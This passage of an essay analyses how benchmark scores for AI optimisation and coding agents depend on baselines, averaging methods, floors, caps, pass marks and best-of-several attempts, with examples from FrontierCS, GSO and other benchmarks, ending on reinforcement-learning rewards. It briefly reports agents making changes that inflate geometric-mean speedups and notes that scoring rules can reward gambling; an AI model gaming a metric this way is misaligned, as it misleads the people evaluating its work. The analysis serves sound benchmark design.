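Changing the test instances can alter a conclusion as much as changing the baseline. LEHD, another neural method, had a gap of 0.72% on an established benchmark, but 10% on the easier instances in *FrontierCO* and 77% on the hard ones. Feng and colleagues attribute much of this increase to differences in size and structure between LEHD's training maps and the test maps. The 77% figure also includes failures, which count as a gap of 100%, such as the largest map, with 10 million cities, for which LEHD produced no tour within the hour.

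The study by Lv and colleagues isolates the effect of the baseline more cleanly. The four agents had to improve EAX, whose original version keeps a population of 300 tours. The researchers also ran the original version with a population of 100 and no other change. The table shows the results on the 21 test instances, with scores calculated from the average gaps and the best-known tours as the reference.

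| Program | Average gap | Score, original EAX as baseline | Score, EAX with 100 tours as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original EAX (300 tours) | 2.2405% | 0 | −156 |
| EAX with 100 tours | 0.0143% | 0.994 | 0 |
| Kimi-code | 0.0144% | 0.994 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 0.0203% | 0.991 | −0.42 |
| Zcode | 0.0511% | 0.977 | −2.57 |
| Codex | 0.0734% | 0.967 | −4.13 |

All four agents appear to have done nearly perfect work when compared with the original program, but to have achieved nothing when compared with the version with one changed setting. Lv and colleagues conclude that changing this setting alone would have produced much of the agents' apparent advantage. A designer who had tested only the original program would have missed this, even without meaning to flatter the agents.

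The stronger baseline also distorts the scores, by making small differences look large. Codex's program scores −4.13, but its tours are on average only 0.07% longer than the best known. For most practical purposes, the four agents' programs and the adjusted EAX are equally good.

The adjusted version, with 100 tours, may not be stronger than the original on every instance. The original program matched the best-known length in 7 of its 210 test runs, while the adjusted version did so once. On the smaller development instances, all four agents beat the adjusted version, and Codex, which came last in the final test, had the lowest average gap.

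When the agents had to write programs from scratch, they beat the human algorithms on the flow-shop problem but fell far behind the human solver on the travelling salesman problem. Lv and colleagues point to the greater complexity of the second problem, but the strength of the human programs may also help to explain the result. The better of the two human flow-shop programs was about 2.1% from the best-known results on the test instances, whereas the adjusted EAX, the travelling salesman solver, was only 0.014% from them. The agents therefore had a much weaker human program to beat on the flow-shop problem.

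## How averaging across instances can change the ranking

If a score has no floor or cap, changing the baseline on one instance never changes which of two solvers scores higher on that instance. But when a designer averages scores across several instances, a new baseline can reverse the solvers' ranking even though their results haven't changed.

### Two solvers and two baselines

Suppose solver A finds a route costing 10 on one instance and 40 on another, and solver B finds routes costing 20 on both. The score on each instance is the baseline's cost divided by the solver's cost, so a route that costs half as much as the baseline's scores 2.

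If the baseline routes cost 10 and 40, the same as A's, then A scores 1 on both instances. B scores 10/20 = 0.50 on the first and 40/20 = 2 on the second, so B leads with an average of 1.25. If the baseline routes cost 20 and 20, the same as B's, then B scores 1 on both instances. A scores 2 and 0.50, so A leads with an average of 1.25.

The baseline's cost on an instance multiplies every score on that instance, so it acts as a weight in the average. The first baseline gives the second instance, where B is better, four times the weight of the first instance. The second baseline weights the two instances equally, so A's very low-cost route on the first instance puts A ahead.

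Capping each score at 1 reverses both rankings. With the first baseline, B's score of 2 becomes 1 and its average falls to 0.75, behind A's 1. With the second baseline, A's average falls to 0.75 and B leads. Under the cap, a solver whose own results are the baseline always averages 1, the highest possible average.

| Average | A, baseline (10, 40) | B, baseline (10, 40) | A, baseline (20, 20) | B, baseline (20, 20) |
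|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Ordinary mean, scores capped at 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean, scores capped at 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |

Two-anchor scores can reverse the ranking in the same way, because their slopes differ between instances. A saves 10 more than B on the first instance and B saves 20 more than A on the second, so A has the higher average only if the second pair of anchors is more than twice as far apart as the first.

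The ranking can also depend on whether the designer averages scores within each problem first. Sun and colleagues have 6,482 test instances of 36 problems. They average the scores for each problem's instances and then average the 36 results, which gives every problem the same weight. Suppose one problem has 10 instances and another has 90. One solver scores 1.0 on every instance of the small problem and 0.5 on every instance of the large one, while a second solver scores 0.6 and 0.7. The first solver leads by 0.75 to 0.65 if the problems count equally, but trails by 0.55 to 0.69 if the instances count equally.

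### Why the baseline cancels in a geometric mean

The *geometric mean* of two numbers is the square root of their product, and for *n* numbers it is the *n*th root. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, recommended it for normalised results because the choice of baseline does not affect the comparison. If the baseline's costs are *b*₁ and *b*₂ and a solver's are *c*₁ and *c*₂, the geometric mean of the solver's scores is

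√((*b*₁/*c*₁) × (*b*₂/*c*₂)) = √(*b*₁*b*₂) / √(*c*₁*c*₂)

The numerator is the same for every solver, so it cancels when you divide one solver's mean by another's. A and B tie under any baseline because 10 × 40 and 20 × 20 both equal 400.

With a geometric mean, the ranking is independent of the baselines only if the scores are plain ratios. Capping the scores can make the ranking depend on the baselines, as the table shows, and so can using a two-anchor score. In a two-anchor score, the distance between the anchors cancels when A and B are compared, but the baseline also appears in the numerator, baseline − cost, where it does not cancel. Suppose A's costs on two instances are 10 and 40, and B's are 20 and 20. If the baselines are 30 and 50, the products of the numerators are 20 × 10 = 200 for A and 10 × 30 = 300 for B, so B leads. If the baselines are 21 and 100, the products are 11 × 60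 = 660 for A and 1 × 80 = 80 for B, so A leads.

Two-anchor scores also cause a problem for the geometric mean, because a solution that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a single 0 makes the mean 0. A solver that scores 0.9 on 99 instances and 0 on the hundredth gets the same mean as one that scores 0 on every instance. Designers can replace zeros with a small number, but the mean then depends on which number they choose. This solver's mean is 0.84 if the replacement is 0.001 and 0.78 if it is 0.000001.

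In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) replied to Fleming and Wallace that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". His example, taken from their paper, has two programs that make up 60% and 40% of a workload. Processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time on them, Y takes 10 and 80, and Z takes 40 and 20. The weighted average times are 28, 38 and 32, so Y is the slowest. The weighted geometric means are 26.4, 23.0 and 30.3, which would make Y the fastest.

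Smith proposes adding up the results first and normalising afterwards. A's routes cost 50 in total and B's cost 40, so B does 1.25 times as well whatever the baseline. This is the right answer for a company that has to drive all the routes. But adding requires a common unit, and large instances again dominate the total. With the geometric mean, halving the cost of one instance makes up for doubling the cost of another, whatever their sizes.

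Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* compares solvers using the shifted geometric mean, a compromise between the ordinary and geometric means. The calculation adds a constant, the shift, to every value, takes the geometric mean and then subtracts the constant. With a shift of 10, A's costs give √(20 × 50) − 10, or 21.6, and B's give 20, so B wins instead of tying. Larger shifts move the results towards the ordinary averages of 25 and 20. The shift keeps values near zero from dominating the mean, but shifts of 10 seconds and 10 minutes can produce different rankings.

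### Harmonic means of speedups

Benchmarks that ask AI systems to make programs faster often report the speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new one. *GSO* (2025) shows how the geometric mean of speedups can mislead. A change that makes one test 10 times slower and another 1,000 times faster has a geometric mean speedup of 10. The paper reports that AI agents make such changes.

*GSO* therefore uses the harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Here it is 2/(10 + 0.001), or 0.20. If each test originally took one second, the two now take 10.001 seconds in total instead of 2, so the program runs at a fifth of its former speed overall. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also reports a harmonic mean for AlgoTune, a set of 154 tasks on speeding up algorithms.

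The harmonic mean matches the total running time only if every test took equally long under the baseline. Changing the baseline changes how much weight each test gets, which is why the order of A and B by harmonic mean reverses in the table.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026) shows that the harmonic mean of speedups gives the same ranking as the average relative saving, provided that incorrect and slower programs count as no change. If a system halves the running time on one task and changes nothing on another, its average saving is 0.25 and its harmonic mean speedup is 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33. The geometric mean can give a different ranking. Hy4-Preview has the benchmark's highest geometric mean speedup, 2.13, but GPT-6 Astra has the highest main score, which ranks systems in the same order as the harmonic mean. A few very large speedups can cause this difference. Speedups of 16 and 1 have a geometric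 mean of 4 and a harmonic mean of 1.88, while two speedups of 3 have a geometric and harmonic mean of 3.

Very low values can cause the opposite problem by dominating a harmonic mean. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks that takes the harmonic mean of each system's speedup relative to an expert's. The scoring code raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001. The audit found that the ten worst tasks can account for more than half of the sum of reciprocals. Suppose a system matches the expert on 497 tasks and scores 0.001 on one. That task adds 1,000 to the sum and the other 497 add 1 each, so the score drops from 1 to 0.33. If the minimum were 0.01, the score would be 0.83. A benchmark may reasonably penalise severe slowdowns, as the audit notes, but a reader cannot tell from the mean whether a system was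 mediocre throughout or failed badly a few times.

### Average ranks

Average ranks, the main measure in *Frontier-Eng*, require neither a baseline nor a choice of mean. On the two routes, A and B each come first once and second once, so both average 1.5. They would still tie if A's result on the second route were 4,000 instead of 40, because ranks don't reflect how far apart the results are.

Adding a third solver can break the tie in favour of whichever of A and B beats it on both instances. Suppose solver C finds routes costing 15 and 50. C comes between A and B on the first instance and last on the second, so A's average rank is still 1.5 but B's is now 2. If the third solver is instead D, with costs of 30 and 30, B's average rank is 1.5 and A's is 2.

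*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows that comparing methods by average rank can make two equally good methods appear significantly different when other methods are included. In its example, two classifiers each win on 10 of 20 datasets, by the same margin. When three other classifiers are added, the average ranks of the two become 4 and 2.5, a significant difference under a standard statistical test based on average ranks.

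The same effect can make a researcher's own method look better. Suppose a new method and an existing one each win on half of the instances, and the researcher also enters three weaker variants of the new method. When the existing method wins, the new one comes second. When the new one wins, its variants finish just behind it and the existing method comes fifth. The average ranks are then 1.5 for the new method and 3 for the existing one. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared.

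In *Frontier-Eng*, GPT-5.4 has the best average rank of the nine models, 3.54, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.63. These close averages conceal different results on individual tasks. GPT-5.4 was best or tied for best on 24 of the 47 tasks and Opus on only 9, but GPT-5.4 also came last on 8. An engineer who can try several models on a task would value the 24 first places, while one who must rely on a single model might worry more about the 8 last places.

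Ranks can also change considerably between runs. In the original run, GPT-5.4 had an average rank of 5.68, in the lower part of the table. *Frontier-Eng* replaced these results with a complete retest under the same protocol, which improved the model's average rank by 2.14 and moved it to first place. Its lead of 0.09 over Opus is much smaller than that change, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is the better model.

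### Performance profiles

Dolan and Moré's *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* introduced a method that keeps more information about margins. For each problem, the method divides a solver's running time by the fastest solver's time. The solver's *performance profile* is a curve that shows the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ, for each factor τ. At τ = 1, the curve shows how often the solver was the fastest. At large τ, it shows how often the solver succeeded at all, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for failures.

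One extreme result cannot dominate a profile. With 100 problems, changing the result on one moves the curve by at most 0.01 at any point. However, a profile may not produce a single winner, because the curves can cross. In one of Dolan and Moré's comparisons, the solver LOQO was the fastest on 61% of problems. LOQO and MINOS each solved about 70% within four times the best time, and a third solver, SNOPT, eventually solved over 90%.

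Profiles also depend on who else takes part, because the best solver on each problem sets the standard. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, illustrate this with invented times for three solvers, here called P, Q and R:

| Solver | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
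| R | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

R is within a factor of 2 of the best time on three problems and Q on two, so R seems to be the second-best solver after P. If P is removed, Q is within a factor of 2 of the best time on all five problems, and R is still within it on three. Q is four times as fast as R on the last two problems, but this difference doesn't count when P is included because neither Q nor R is within a factor of 2 of the best time on them.

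Gould and Scott saw the same thing in a real comparison on 207 problems. When they considered factors up to 5, mi35 looked like the worst of three solvers, but it beat one of the others once they removed the best solver. They suggest repeatedly removing the best solver and redrawing the profiles until only two solvers remain. *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam, 2018) averages the successive profiles into one graph, which is more practical for large numbers of solvers. The averaged curves still measure each solver against the others in the set, so they change when the set changes.

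### Pairwise ratings

Another group of methods uses only the outcomes of head-to-head comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a positive strength θ and assumes that system *i* beats system *j* with probability

θ*ᵢ* / (θ*ᵢ* + θ*ⱼ*)

A system of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A program finds the strengths that best fit the observed wins and losses.

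Sun and colleagues report this rating next to the average score, and the two measures rank different systems first. FunSearch, a method that evolves programs, has the highest average, 0.8423, and a rating of 5.56. Greedy Refinement, which repeatedly revises its best program so far, averages 0.8401 but has a higher rating, 5.80. These two systems are close on both measures. The measures differ more on two models that answered without any search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages 0.6500 and o3-mini 0.6495, yet their ratings of 0.92 and 1.45 imply that o3-mini would win 61% of comparisons between them. Claude may have won by larger margins than it lost by, and the rating doesn't take margins into account. The two measures may also weight the problems differently, because the rating compares systems instance by instance.

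Elo ratings express the same kind of strength on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 400 points usually means odds of 10 to 1. The *FrontierCS* leaderboard that Mang and colleagues published on 29 January 2026 includes Elo ratings fitted with the Bradley-Terry model. On the research tasks, Grok 4 has a higher average score than Gemini 2.5 Pro for a single attempt (26.75 against 21.66) but a lower rating (1149 against 1180). On the usual scale, Gemini would win about 54% of comparisons between the two. Gemini also has the higher average score over five attempts (25.74 against 24.01), so Grok's lead on single attempts may have come from a few lucky results.

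Other entrants can still affect how two systems rank under pairwise ratings. When every system attempts every instance, the Bradley-Terry model ranks systems by their total number of wins. For example, A and B each beat the other once. If C enters and loses twice to A but only once to B, A gets the higher rating. If D enters instead and loses more often to B than to A, B gets the higher rating.

The choice of rating method matters more when some systems take part in more comparisons than others. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Bradley-Terry ratings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. Ratings from the original Elo procedure depended heavily on its settings. Benchmarks on which every system attempts every task avoid uneven numbers of comparisons.

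### The FrontierCS Capabilities Index

For *FrontierCS 2*, Mang and colleagues fit a statistical model to the wins and margins from 624 runs, one for each of 13 AI agents on each of 48 tasks. A run's wins are the metrics, such as speed or accuracy, on which the agent beat the human reference in every hidden test. Its margin is the difference between the agent's final score and the reference's.

The model gives each agent a strength and each metric a difficulty, after merging metrics that the same runs always beat or miss together. It also gives each run an effect of its own, which allows an agent to have a good or bad run. The probability of beating a metric is

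1 / (1 + *e*^−(strength + run effect − difficulty))

With a run effect of zero, an agent whose strength equals a metric's difficulty has a 50% chance of beating it, and an agent one unit stronger has a 73% chance. The FrontierCS Capabilities Index multiplies strength by 10 and sets the agent Kimi K2.7 at 0. A ten-point lead therefore multiplies the odds of beating any metric by about 2.7, for the same run effect.

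The model can also place tasks on this scale. A task's difficulty is the index at which an agent would pass it half the time, and the median task's difficulty is about equal to the index of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5. An average rank or a Bradley-Terry rating only compares the agents with one another.

The model uses margins, so it still has to normalise scores. It divides each difference from the reference by the spread of the scores on that task, or by 5.78 points if the spread is smaller than that. A run that passes with a score 12 points above the reference has a margin of 2 if the spread is 6, but only 1 if the spread is 12. The spread is calculated from the agents' own scores, so adding agents can change it. A run that outscores the reference but misses a metric counts only as at least level with the reference, however large its lead.

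Each agent attempted each task only once, and the fitted run effects have a standard deviation of about 20 index points, so one lucky run can make an agent look much stronger on that task. Mang and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the 48 tasks with replacement and refitting the strengths. The resulting intervals separate only agents that are far apart on the index. The index ranks the agents in almost the same order as the share of tasks they passed.

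Even with margins in the model, the index can fail to reflect an unusually good solution. When Muse Wonder 1.0 shrank private database lookups with two checksums, its run counted as a pass like any other. GPT-6.1 Sol reduced the data by far less on the same task but got a slightly higher final score. Mang and colleagues found the checksum idea only by reading the submitted code.

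## What floors, caps and pass marks reward

The comparisons so far treated each system's results as fixed. But a developer can often choose between a safe method and a risky one, and clamping the score affects which one scores better.

### Two gambles

If the greedy baseline route costs 100 and the reference route costs 80, each unit saved adds 0.05 to the two-anchor score. A program that always returns the greedy route scores 0. A second program returns a route costing 90 half the time and one costing 130 the other half. Its average cost is 110, which is worse than the baseline, but its average score is 0.25, because the route costing 90 scores 0.50 and the floor raises the other route's score from −1.50 to 0.

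The cap has the opposite effect. A program that always matches the reference scores 1. A second program returns routes costing 60 or 85 with equal probability, so its average cost is 72.5. The route costing 60 would score 2 without the cap but scores 1 with it, and the route costing 85 scores 0.75. The second program therefore averages 0.875, less than the first, despite its lower average cost.

| Program | Average cost | Average score, no limits | Average score, clamped | Share of routes costing 80 or less | Best of five attempts, clamped |
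|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 or 130 | 110 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Always 80 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 or 85 | 72.5 | 1.375 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Between the floor and the cap, the score is linear, so risk doesn't change the average score. An even gamble between results of 85 and 95 scores 0.50 on average, the same as a certain 90.

A pass mark is a floor and a cap at the same point. If a route passes when it costs 80 or less, a program whose routes always cost 81 never passes, while one whose routes cost 79 or 150 with equal probability passes half the time. A program whose routes reliably cost 80 gains nothing from lowering the cost further.

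If the courier company can check a route before the van leaves, it will discard the route costing 130 and drive the greedy one instead. The bolder program then costs the company 90 or 100, for an average of 95, which scores exactly 0.25. The floor therefore gives the right answer for a user who can always fall back on the baseline, but not for one who has to use whatever the program returns.

A program can provide the fallback itself by keeping the greedy solution and returning it if its search finds nothing better. This works for packing a bag, because the program can add up the value of each load. It doesn't work in the Permutation Guess task, where the objective is the number of proposals and the program cannot take back the ones it has made.

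The cap is harder to justify this way. It suits only users who value a route costing 60 no more than one costing 80, for example when any delivery before noon is equally good.

It also matters whether the evaluator applies the limits before or after averaging. In the algorithmic half of *FrontierCS*, each test case gets a score between 0 and 1 and the final score is the mean, according to Inspect Evals' *Frontier-CS*, the documentation for a public version of the benchmark. A program that is far better than the reference on half the cases and slightly worse on the rest therefore scores below 1. If the evaluator applied the limits after averaging, the program's large gains could offset its small losses.

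### Taking the best of several attempts

Many benchmarks give a system several attempts at each task and report the best score, which makes variation more valuable. The program that returns 90 or 130 averages 0.25 per attempt, but at least one of five attempts will almost certainly return 90, so its expected best score is 0.48. Taking the best of five also removes nearly all of the cap's penalty on the program that returns 60 or 85.

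Scoring models by their best attempt instead of their average can reverse a ranking. In the first *FrontierCS* results, from December 2025, Mang and colleagues gave each model five attempts at 107 algorithmic problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher average than Grok 4, 13.83 against 13.25, but Grok 4 had the higher best-of-five score, 26.42 against 25.83. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

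The leaderboard that Mang and colleagues published in January 2026 has larger ones. On the algorithmic problems, Gemini 3.0 Pro leads GPT-5.2 Thinking by only 1.47 points on average (34.58 to 33.11) but by 8.9 on the best of five (56.09 to 47.19). On the research problems, Gemini leads by 9 points on average and by only 0.3 on the best of five. The size of Gemini's lead therefore depends heavily on which measure is used.

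A best-of-five score is the right measure for a user who can pay for five attempts and reliably pick the best. For a user with one attempt, the average is more relevant, and the worst result may matter too. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a leaderboard for 34 long software tasks, uses the mean of five runs as its main figure and publishes the best and worst runs next to it.

Competitions face a related problem when teams can submit more than once. Suppose a team's first submission scores 1 on one problem and 0 on another, and its second does the reverse. Each submission averages 0.50, but combining the best score on each problem would average 1. The rules of *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026), a contest in designing optimisation algorithms, prevent this by requiring all of a team's problem scores in a round to come from the same submission.

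*FrontierCS 2* also limits selection by running only one version of an agent's code on the hidden tests. During a run, the agent can submit as many versions as it likes and gets a score for each on a set of development tests. At the end, it has to name one as final. Mang and colleagues don't pick the best development version for the agent, because they regard the choice as part of a researcher's work.

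### Programs that work but score nothing

A floor at the baseline gives a program that runs but does worse than the baseline the same score as one that crashes. In the December 2025 results, Mang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to write programs that ran without errors and stayed within the limits, but on the algorithmic problems most of them were worse than the trivial baseline and scored 0. Its average on those problems was 5.84, the lowest of the nine models.

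On the research problems, Sonnet averaged 24.65 and came fourth. Part of the reason may be where the scale starts. In the Symbolic Regression task, for example, Claude Opus 4.5's working solutions earned around 50 points with limited optimisation. A developer who wanted a higher algorithmic score would do well to make the model more ambitious, even if more of its programs crashed, because most of the programs put at risk already score 0.

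Very different systems can have similar averages under the same floor. For a single attempt at the algorithmic problems, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 14.95 and Grok 4 averaged 13.67. Opus beat the baseline on 54% of the problems, but Grok reportedly did so on only 15%. Grok must therefore have averaged about 91 points on the problems where it scored at all, compared with about 28 for Opus.

Grok's 15% may be a misprint. Even counting only its best of five attempts, the model averaged about 57 points on the problems where it scored, so an average of 91 on first attempts would be surprising. The January 2026 leaderboard does not resolve this, because it leaves out Opus 4.5 and how often models beat the baseline.

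In a milder and more plausible example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the baseline on 57% of the research problems and GPT-5 Thinking on 47%, yet their average scores were close, at 24.65 and 23.74. GPT-5 Thinking made up most of the difference by scoring higher on the problems where it beat the baseline, with an average of about 51 points against 43. Reporting the share of problems above the baseline next to the average, as *FrontierCS* did in December 2025, lets readers see when models with similar averages differ in how often they succeed.

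A designer can also give some credit for results worse than the usual baseline. Bespoke Labs, which builds benchmarks for AI agents, reserves scores from 0 to 0.1 for weaker baselines on some tasks. This helps to separate poor programs from broken ones, but it does little to discourage gambling. Suppose a cost of 130 scores 0, the greedy cost of 100 scores 0.10 and the reference still scores 1, with straight lines in between. The program that always returns the greedy route now scores 0.10, but the one that returns routes costing 90 or 130 equally often averages 0.275. Gambling still scores higher because the score falls much more slowly for results worse than the greedy baseline than it rises for better ones.

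### What a cap hides

A cap does little harm until many systems reach it, when it can make the best ones look equal. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) measured this in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* by rescoring published results in several ways. On ALE-Bench, the set of 40 programming contests, they had results for 145 models. They grouped the top ten into tiers, starting a new tier whenever a model was significantly worse than the leader of the current one.

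The benchmark's official performance figures separate the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues replaced them with a pass mark at the level of the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and all ten fell into one tier. Partial credit for results below the pass mark did not restore the tiers, because the models differed mainly in how far they exceeded it, and 47.8% of all runs did exceed it. A score that kept rising above the pass mark restored the three tiers.

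The table compares the three scoring methods on four benchmarks. The reference is the median human on ALE-Bench, a standard solver on AlgoTune, an expert's speedup on SWE-fficiency and a gold medal on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with a pass mark | Tiers with a score capped at the reference | Tiers with room above the reference |
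|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Letting scores rise above the reference helped separate the models on the two benchmarks where runs beat it most often. On SWE-fficiency it produced slightly fewer tiers than the capped score, and on MLE-bench it separated the models less well than the pass mark did. Dong and colleagues attribute the MLE-bench result to noise from a few extreme values in the competitions' metrics.

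When every system reaches a pass mark, the usual response is to raise it. Dong and colleagues tested this by moving the mark on ALE-Bench from the median human to the winner of each contest. This separated the top ten models released after 2025 into two tiers. But 73% of all models released after 2025 then scored 0 on every task, as did 89% of the earlier ones. A higher pass mark distinguishes stronger systems but stops distinguishing weaker ones, whereas a graded score can do both.

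Recent comparisons on *FrontierCS* have many ties, which may also come from the cap. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared EvoTrias, their system for repeatedly improving programs, with five others on 30 of the benchmark's problems. EvoTrias tied in 58 of the 150 comparisons. Both systems scored 100 in 29 of the ties and 0 in 16. The other 13 were at scores in between, such as 75.

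The cap could therefore explain at most half of the ties, and we would need the raw results to tell whether it does. Two programs that both score 100 may have beaten the reference by different amounts or found the same perfect solution. Similarly, programs tied at 0 may have crashed or narrowly missed the baseline. The ties at 75 must have some other cause, such as a task with only a few possible scores.

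All six systems scored 100 on five of the problems and 0 on two, so these seven don't distinguish between the systems. EvoTrias leads the second-best system by 3.49 points over all 30 problems, and would lead by about 4.5 points without the seven.

### Leaving room above the reference

Publishing a second score without the cap can show what the cap hides. The software described in *Frontier-CS* can return both a bounded and an unbounded score for the same program. Mang and colleagues first offered this option for the algorithmic problems and now offer it for the research problems too. Its stated purpose is to support methods that keep evolving a program, which need to detect improvements in a solution that already scores 100. The unbounded score would also show whether the ties at 100 in the EvoTrias comparison are real.

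Publishing an unbounded score does not change what a developer gains from the leaderboard if the ranking still uses the bounded one. But ranking by the unbounded score could let a single task with a weak reference dominate the average.

Another approach is to give the reference less than full marks. The Square Packing task gives the human packing 95 points and keeps 5 for better ones, while Bespoke Labs typically gives a strong reference 0.5. The number of points left above the reference affects whether a risk is worth taking, as the second gamble shows. Suppose full marks now require a cost of 60, with straight lines between the anchors. If the reference scores 0.95, a certain cost of 80 still scores higher than the gamble between 60 and 85, by 0.95 to 0.86. If the reference scores 0.50, the gamble scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.50, which is the right result for a user who wants the lowest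 average cost. Keeping only 5 points for better results records that someone beat the reference but doesn't make it worth taking a risk to do so.

Dong and colleagues propose a logarithmic score that gives the reference a score of 1 and is capped at 3. The gamble between 60 and 85 then averages 1.51 and beats the certain 80. They keep the cap because, without it, a SWE-fficiency task on which the expert achieved a speedup of only 1.001 would account for a third of the total score. On ALE-Bench, the cap affects 4% of runs. If it affected many more, they would replace the reference with a stronger one.

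Their score keeps the floor at the baseline, so it still rewards the first gamble. The program that returns 90 or 130 averages 0.24, while the one that always returns the greedy route scores 0. For a benchmark whose users cannot fall back on the baseline, a floor somewhat below 0 would be better. With a floor of −1, for example, the gamble would average −0.25 under the ordinary two-anchor score, below the safe program's 0.

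### Pass marks on several metrics

When a task has several metrics, a combined score lets a good result on one make up for a bad result on another. *FrontierCS 2* reports such a score, but its main measure is the pass rate, and a run passes only if it meets every threshold. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 12 agents, passed 58% of its runs, and every other agent passed fewer than half. On 16 of the 48 tasks, no agent passed.

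Most runs with a higher combined score than the reference failed, but Mang and colleagues report that some runs with an equal or lower score passed. On the video-generation task, GPT-6 Astra's program was faster than the reference on every clip, and its videos were on average closer to those from the full calculation. It failed because the image quality of two clips was outside the permitted range.

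Whether that is too harsh depends on the user. A studio that checks every clip could redo two of them, while a service that sends videos straight to customers might prefer the slower program. The rule also becomes stricter as a task gains conditions. A program with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of five thresholds passes about 59% of the time.

Separate thresholds direct effort towards the metric closest to failing. They protect users from a program that gains speed by giving wrong answers, but a large improvement can also earn nothing. The clearest case is the private-lookup task, in which Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced rarely needed values with two checksums. The original server sends one of these values for every group of entries in the database, because asking for only the one the user needs would reveal what the user looked up before.

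Two checksums are enough because only two groups' values can have changed, and the user already knows which two. Disk arrays use the same method to recover data from two failed disks. A pass mark alone, however, would have given an agent no reason to look for this method once its replies were slightly smaller than the reference's.

Thresholds also don't protect anything the designer leaves out. In a task on circuits that decide which network packet to send next, the agents had to beat the reference on throughput and delay. Claude Opus 5.5's circuit was the fastest, and the combined score ranked it first. On the largest test it was also the biggest of the three passing circuits, but neither the score nor the pass rule counted size. Gemini 4 Argon passed with a circuit of roughly the original size. Mang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like theirs will need to report such side effects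 alongside the pass result.

Some benchmarks measure how far a run exceeds the pass mark but discard the figure. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents that work through a command line, compare a measured quantity with a threshold and report only whether the run passed. They reran 13 of these tasks with tests that also printed the quantity. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, all the runs by three models passed, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9, compared with 1.3 for the other two models. Printing the figure took one or two lines of code per task.

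### Managers with bonus limits

These benchmark results show what limits hide, but they are little evidence of whether anyone changes their behaviour because of a limit. Research on managers' pay has tested this directly. Many bonus plans pay nothing until profit reaches a minimum, then pay more as profit rises, up to a maximum. Managers have some control over the profit they report for a given year because the accounts include estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay.

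In *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, Healy (1985) found that managers tended to choose estimates that lowered reported profit when it was above the bonus scheme's maximum or below its minimum, and estimates that raised it when it was in between. Profit above the maximum adds nothing to this year's bonus, and a manager whose profit is below the minimum has no bonus to lose. In both cases, moving profit to next year may increase next year's bonus.

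Later studies support the first of these effects more strongly than the second. In *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings*, Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995) used confidential data on bonus plans and also found that managers lowered reported profit when their bonus was at its maximum. They found no such effect below the minimum and argued that Healy's method had probably produced his result there. In *Additional Evidence on Bonus Plans and Income Management*, Gaver, Gaver and Austin (1995) found that managers below the minimum tended to raise reported profit, which fits a preference for steady results better than a response to the bonus.

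## What happens when a model is trained on the score

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program computes a reward for each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the best-rewarded ones more likely. For an optimisation task, the program checks whether the answer is feasible, calculates the objective and applies a formula, so training needs no human judge. The model learns to produce whatever the formula rewards, which may not be what the designer intended.

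### A reward with a penalty for infeasible answers

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *NP-ENGINE*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on ten NP-hard tasks, such as packing a bag, scheduling meetings and finding short tours. The model reasons in text and then states its solution. Its reward is the sum of two parts:

- For format, it gets 1 if the answer follows the prescribed layout and −1 otherwise.
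- For the solution, it gets −1.5 if the solution is infeasible. Otherwise it gets a ratio score that compares the solution with one from a heuristic.

The heuristic is the reference. For tours, it builds several nearest-neighbour routes and improves them with small changes until no change helps or time runs out.

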